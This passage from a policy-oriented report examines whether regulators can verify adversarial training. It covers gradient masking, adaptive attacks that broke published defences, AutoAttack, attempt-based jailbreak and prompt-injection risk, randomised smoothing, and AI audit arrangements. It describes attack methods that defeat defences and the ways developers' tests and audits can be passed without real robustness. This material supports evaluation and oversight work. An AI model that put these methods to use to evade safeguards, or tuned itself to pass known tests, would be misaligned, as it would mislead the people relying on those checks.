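The developer would pay for the computing, and a large one could recover the money from millions of customers. A small maker of medical software might have to spend almost as much on training but recover it from a few dozen hospitals, and it would pay again whenever it retrained the model. It may also lack people who can do the work. Raff and colleagues cite the survey of 28 companies by Siva Kumar and colleagues, in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Such a company also could not use OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it for internal use.

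A company that rents someone else's model depends on the supplier for adversarial training. A company that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on its own data may accidentally weaken the model's protection. The best measured example is in malware detection. McFadden and colleagues found that hardened detectors lost some of their protection when they were updated monthly on ordinary new apps, but kept it when the updates included newly altered malware.

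Fine-tuning can remove the protection that adversarial training adds, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for open models. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, it noted that others would decide how to keep systems built on it safe. A rule that applied only to the original developer could require work that later fine-tuning undoes. A rule that applied to everyone who fine-tunes a model would make thousands of small companies repeat the work, and many would lack both the original training attacks and the means to produce new ones. Developers could reduce this burden by publishing a set of training attacks with each open model, but attackers could study the set too.

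Users would bear the loss of accuracy, whoever paid for the computing. If adversarial training makes a hospital's scan-reading system miss more tumours, patients are worse off even if nobody ever attacks the system. A regulator who required the training would have to weigh those missed tumours against the attacks it prevented.

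## Whether an outsider can check that it has worked

A regulator can't weigh the drawbacks of adversarial training against its benefits without knowing how well the trained model resists attack. The developer holds most of the evidence and has an interest in a good result.

### Records of training and tests of resistance

A company's records can prove that adversarial training took place, but not that the training attacks were strong enough for it to work. Wong and colleagues found, for example, that one-step training can suddenly leave a network with no resistance to PGD. In one such collapse, described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against PGD fell sharply around the 13th pass through the training data, while its accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped. A company that tested only with its own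 training attack would have seen its results improve as the protection disappeared.

Many-step training can fail in the same way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers had trained a CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step attack designed for this format and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the developers' attack, then lowered it to 30% with a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues' network, which had no encoding, was 47% accurate under the same perturbation budget. A company could therefore document its adversarial training truthfully and still sell a network that is easier to fool than one trained by the standard method.

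### Gradient masking

Thermometer encoding looked strong because it interfered with the attacks used to test it. Attacks such as PGD search for inputs that fool the model by following the gradient of the loss. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, the search fails even though such inputs still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Small changes to the inputs can fool a classifier. The two-input classifier in the earlier worked example had weights of (2, −1) and correctly gave the input (1, 0.5) a positive score of 1.5. An attacker who could change each value by 0.6 fooled it with (0.4, 1.1), which scores −0.3.

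Suppose the developer multiplies both weights by 1,000. Every score becomes 1,000 times larger, but every classification stays the same. The gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, which is now about e⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, and a computer rounds that to zero. FGSM therefore leaves the input unchanged and fails. PGD also fails unless its random starting point already fools the model. Yet (0.4, 1.1) still fools the model, with a score of −300.

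Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. The network appeared to have 79.7% robust accuracy under an improved version of PGD that used the ordinary loss, but other attacks reduced that to about 40%. The network's developers had reported 43.2%, but a tester who relied only on that version of PGD could have reported nearly twice that.

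Developers can mask gradients without meaning to, for example by adding a rounding step or some randomness. Athalye and colleagues list signs that a tester can look for:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attacker who can only query the model does better than one with full access.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
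- A larger perturbation budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

None of these should happen if the gradient search is working properly. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not catch every case.

### How researchers broke published defences

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found gradient masking in seven. They broke six of those completely and one partly. When a defence contained a rounding step, they ran the real model forwards but used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. When it contained randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Averaging reduced one model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although the team behind its randomised defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible.

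The two defences without gradient masking were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the results reported for either. This is good evidence for the method when the developer uses a strong attack.

Developers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but their tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences, even though almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks. They needed no new techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, worked out what the original tests might have missed, and built an attack around that weakness. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

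Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. A rule that gave companies credit for each extra defence could therefore reward them for making a model less robust.

These developers had published their methods, and expert reviewers had accepted the papers. An inspector who only reads a company's test report is unlikely to do better than those reviewers. The inspector needs access to the model and its code, and help from people who can design attacks.

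### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test that anyone could run without tuning it for each model. It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and one that uses only the model's output scores. The model fails on a picture if any of the four fools it. The last attack doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a model whose gradients are masked.

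Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models without randomness had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9% for one CIFAR-10 network, and from 64.3% to zero for one network for handwritten digits. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

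Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a regulator could use it the same way. A model that fails is weak, but passing doesn't rule out a successful attack designed for that particular model. Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate these adaptive attacks. A company that knows the official test in advance can also design its model to pass.

### Why language models have no equivalent

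For image classifiers, a program that needs little computation usually finds adversarial examples better than a person can. Nasr and colleagues report that for language models, people have generally done better than programs. GCG, a standard attack program, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token ending to a prompt, and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. When such a program fails, the tester can't tell whether the model resisted a strong attack or the program was too weak to test it.

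Success is also harder to define, because a language model can give many answers to the same prompt and developers disagree about which requests it should refuse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that some robustness tests even count respect for copyright as a security property. *Position* (2025) adds that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure.

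Nasr and colleagues found no common test for the 12 defences they broke, so they mostly followed each developer's own procedure. They warn that the results may not be comparable between defences. Xu and colleagues object to relying on the attack success rate alone, because an attack with a high rate may not work reliably when repeated. They propose 14 measures of attacks, defences and the judges that score them, and report that these often contradict conclusions drawn from the success rate.

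OpenAI's GPT-Red beat human red-teamers in the company's own test, which suggests that a strong automated test for language models is possible. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. Even if OpenAI shared it, a regulator would need a different attacker to check GPT-5.6 independently, because OpenAI trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks. Human testing has gaps too, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that red-teaming regularly fails to identify weaknesses before release.

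### What a pass mark has to specify

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness in terms of the worst permitted attack:

robustness = 1 − the highest risk that any permitted attack can cause

A tester can try only some of the permitted attacks, so a test can show that a model is less robust than its developer believes, but cannot show that it is as robust as the result suggests. Robustness is also undefined until someone decides which attacks to permit and how to measure the risk.

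Suppose a regulator wants to require that an email assistant leak private data in at most 2% of attacked tasks. The table gives an invented example of the details the rule would need.

| Detail | Example | Problem if the rule omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker can write anything in an incoming email and knows how the developer trained the model | The company tests only crude injections |
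| Attacker's budget | Five experts for two weeks, with $50,000 of computing | The testers stop early and report that they found nothing |
| Number of attempts | Up to 1,000 per task | A low rate per attempt hides a high chance of eventual success |
| Measure of harm | Private data reaches the attacker | A rude reply counts the same as a stolen file |
| Loss of usefulness | The assistant still completes at least 97% of the ordinary tasks it completed before | An assistant that refuses everything passes |
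| Renewal | Every six months and after each new version | An old result covers a model that nobody has tested |

Researchers would object to the limit on the attacker's budget. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to artificially restrict an attacker's computing power, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in a day. But a regulator has reason to ask what an attack would cost, because few criminals would spend $50,000 to read one person's email. The limit should match what the best-funded likely attacker would spend, and the regulator would have to raise it as attacks became more profitable.

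The 2% limit is a judgement about acceptable harm, and experiments can't settle it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls for clearer guidance on how evidence about robustness should affect decisions to accept a risk.

### From one attempt to a thousand

OpenAI reported that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

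1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. After 10,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a success rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to make about 300,000 attempts without success.

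Real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, which makes the formula overstate the danger. In an extreme case, one task in 2,000 might be vulnerable to every attempt and the rest to none. The average success rate would still be 0.05%, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen task would have only a 0.05% chance of success.

Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. The programs that Nasr and colleagues used revised their attacks in response to the results, so a late attempt could be much more likely to succeed than an early one. An operator may be able to limit the number of attempts by blocking an account after a few suspicious messages. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak, other people can succeed on their first try.

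Testers should let attackers adapt over the full number of attempts and measure how often they succeed at least once. Calculating this from a per-attempt success rate usually assumes that attempts are independent. For harms that add up, such as spam, the total number of successes matters more, and its average is the same whether or not attempts are independent. At a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, a million attempts produce 500 successes on average.

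### Certified robustness

For some models, an outsider can check a mathematical guarantee without having to find the best attack. The most widely used method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which HITRUST gives as an example of a defence against evasion. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of a picture and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
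2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the labels.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.
4. Use the counts to calculate a radius, R, within which no change to the picture can alter the answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

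The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the second most common label can't become the most common. An inspector can repeat the count with fresh noise instead of trusting the developer's tests. The probabilities are estimates, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of error.

The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated by squaring the change to each number in the picture, adding the squares and taking the square root. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3/255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 picture. Changing every number by the usual budget of 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. A sticker that changes 150 numbers by half their range gives a distance of about 6. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of less than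 half a brightness step to every number.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that the method needs a lot of extra computing. More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes pictures harder to classify. The guarantee is only that small changes won't alter the answer, not that the answer is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", which gets around certified defences, without disproving their mathematics, by making changes that are hard to notice but larger than the radius.

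Other methods of certification have worked well on easy tasks. The most robust handwritten-digit network in Croce and Hein's study had a proven minimum robust accuracy of 93.3%, and AutoAttack measured 94.0%, so a better attack could have lowered the measured accuracy by less than one percentage point. Chatbots have no comparable guarantee, because nobody has a suitable measure of distance between prompts.

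### Whether test results can support regulation

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators are wrong to expect tests of AI to work like tests of cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because physics relates speed to the force of the impact. Drug trials similarly rely on biological theory to choose patients whose results will apply to others. No such theory connects a neural network's behaviour on one input with its behaviour on another.

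One paper describes a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, then explain how to build a bomb to a child who words the question differently. The paper concludes that high-risk uses need human approval, and that users of low-risk systems need clear warnings about failures.

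Experiments described earlier support their concern. Teymourian and colleagues found a network that resisted some large changes better than small ones. KataGo learned to handle particular rings of stones but still lost when the rings were slightly different.

Stanovsky and colleagues concede that regulation doesn't require a complete theory, since regulators approve drugs whose side effects they can't fully explain. Certified robustness also provides the kind of inference they say is missing, because a guarantee for changes up to a given size also covers every smaller change.

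Safes may be a better comparison than cars. Testing laboratories rate a safe by how long experts with specified tools need to break into it. The rating doesn't prove that nobody can open the safe faster, but it helps a jeweller decide how often a guard should pass. An adversarial test with stated limits on the attacker's resources could serve a similar purpose for AI. Its rating would be less dependable and need frequent renewal, because a new attack on a model can spread to every copy overnight. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore offer a strong argument against treating a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker one against using tests to reject fragile models or decide how much human oversight a system needs.

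### Who would do the checking

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are due to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed in September 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to do so by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

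Neither the Accord's main commitments nor Reuters' summary of the White House statement on these deadlines mentions adversarial training or robustness to attack. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure models don't hack other systems. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", so it can check a limit on successful jailbreaks if those controls include one. Without such a limit, a model that is easy to jailbreak could pass the audit.

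The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave the biggest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these terms undefined.

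California has gone further on independence. Under two laws signed in September 2026, auditors who check AI controls required by state law must register from 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest would probably affect their judgement. A later executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The laws don't require developers to have an audit, but having one can reduce their liability for harm. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois does require safety audits and that Congress is considering a bill that includes outside evaluation.

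An outside evaluator needs the right skills as well as independence. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and records. Assurance professionals can confirm that a company did its adversarial training, but it takes technical evaluators to find out whether the model resists attack. Desai describes a new service that combines both kinds of work. It pairs a conventional security audit with a certification called AIUC-1 and includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

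Technical evaluators also need enough access. Tramèr and colleagues had the code for every defence they broke. An auditor who can only send a few thousand prompts to a finished chatbot will miss much of what a determined attacker could find. The six companies can write contracts that give auditors the model's parameters, time for adaptive attacks and the right to publish their findings.
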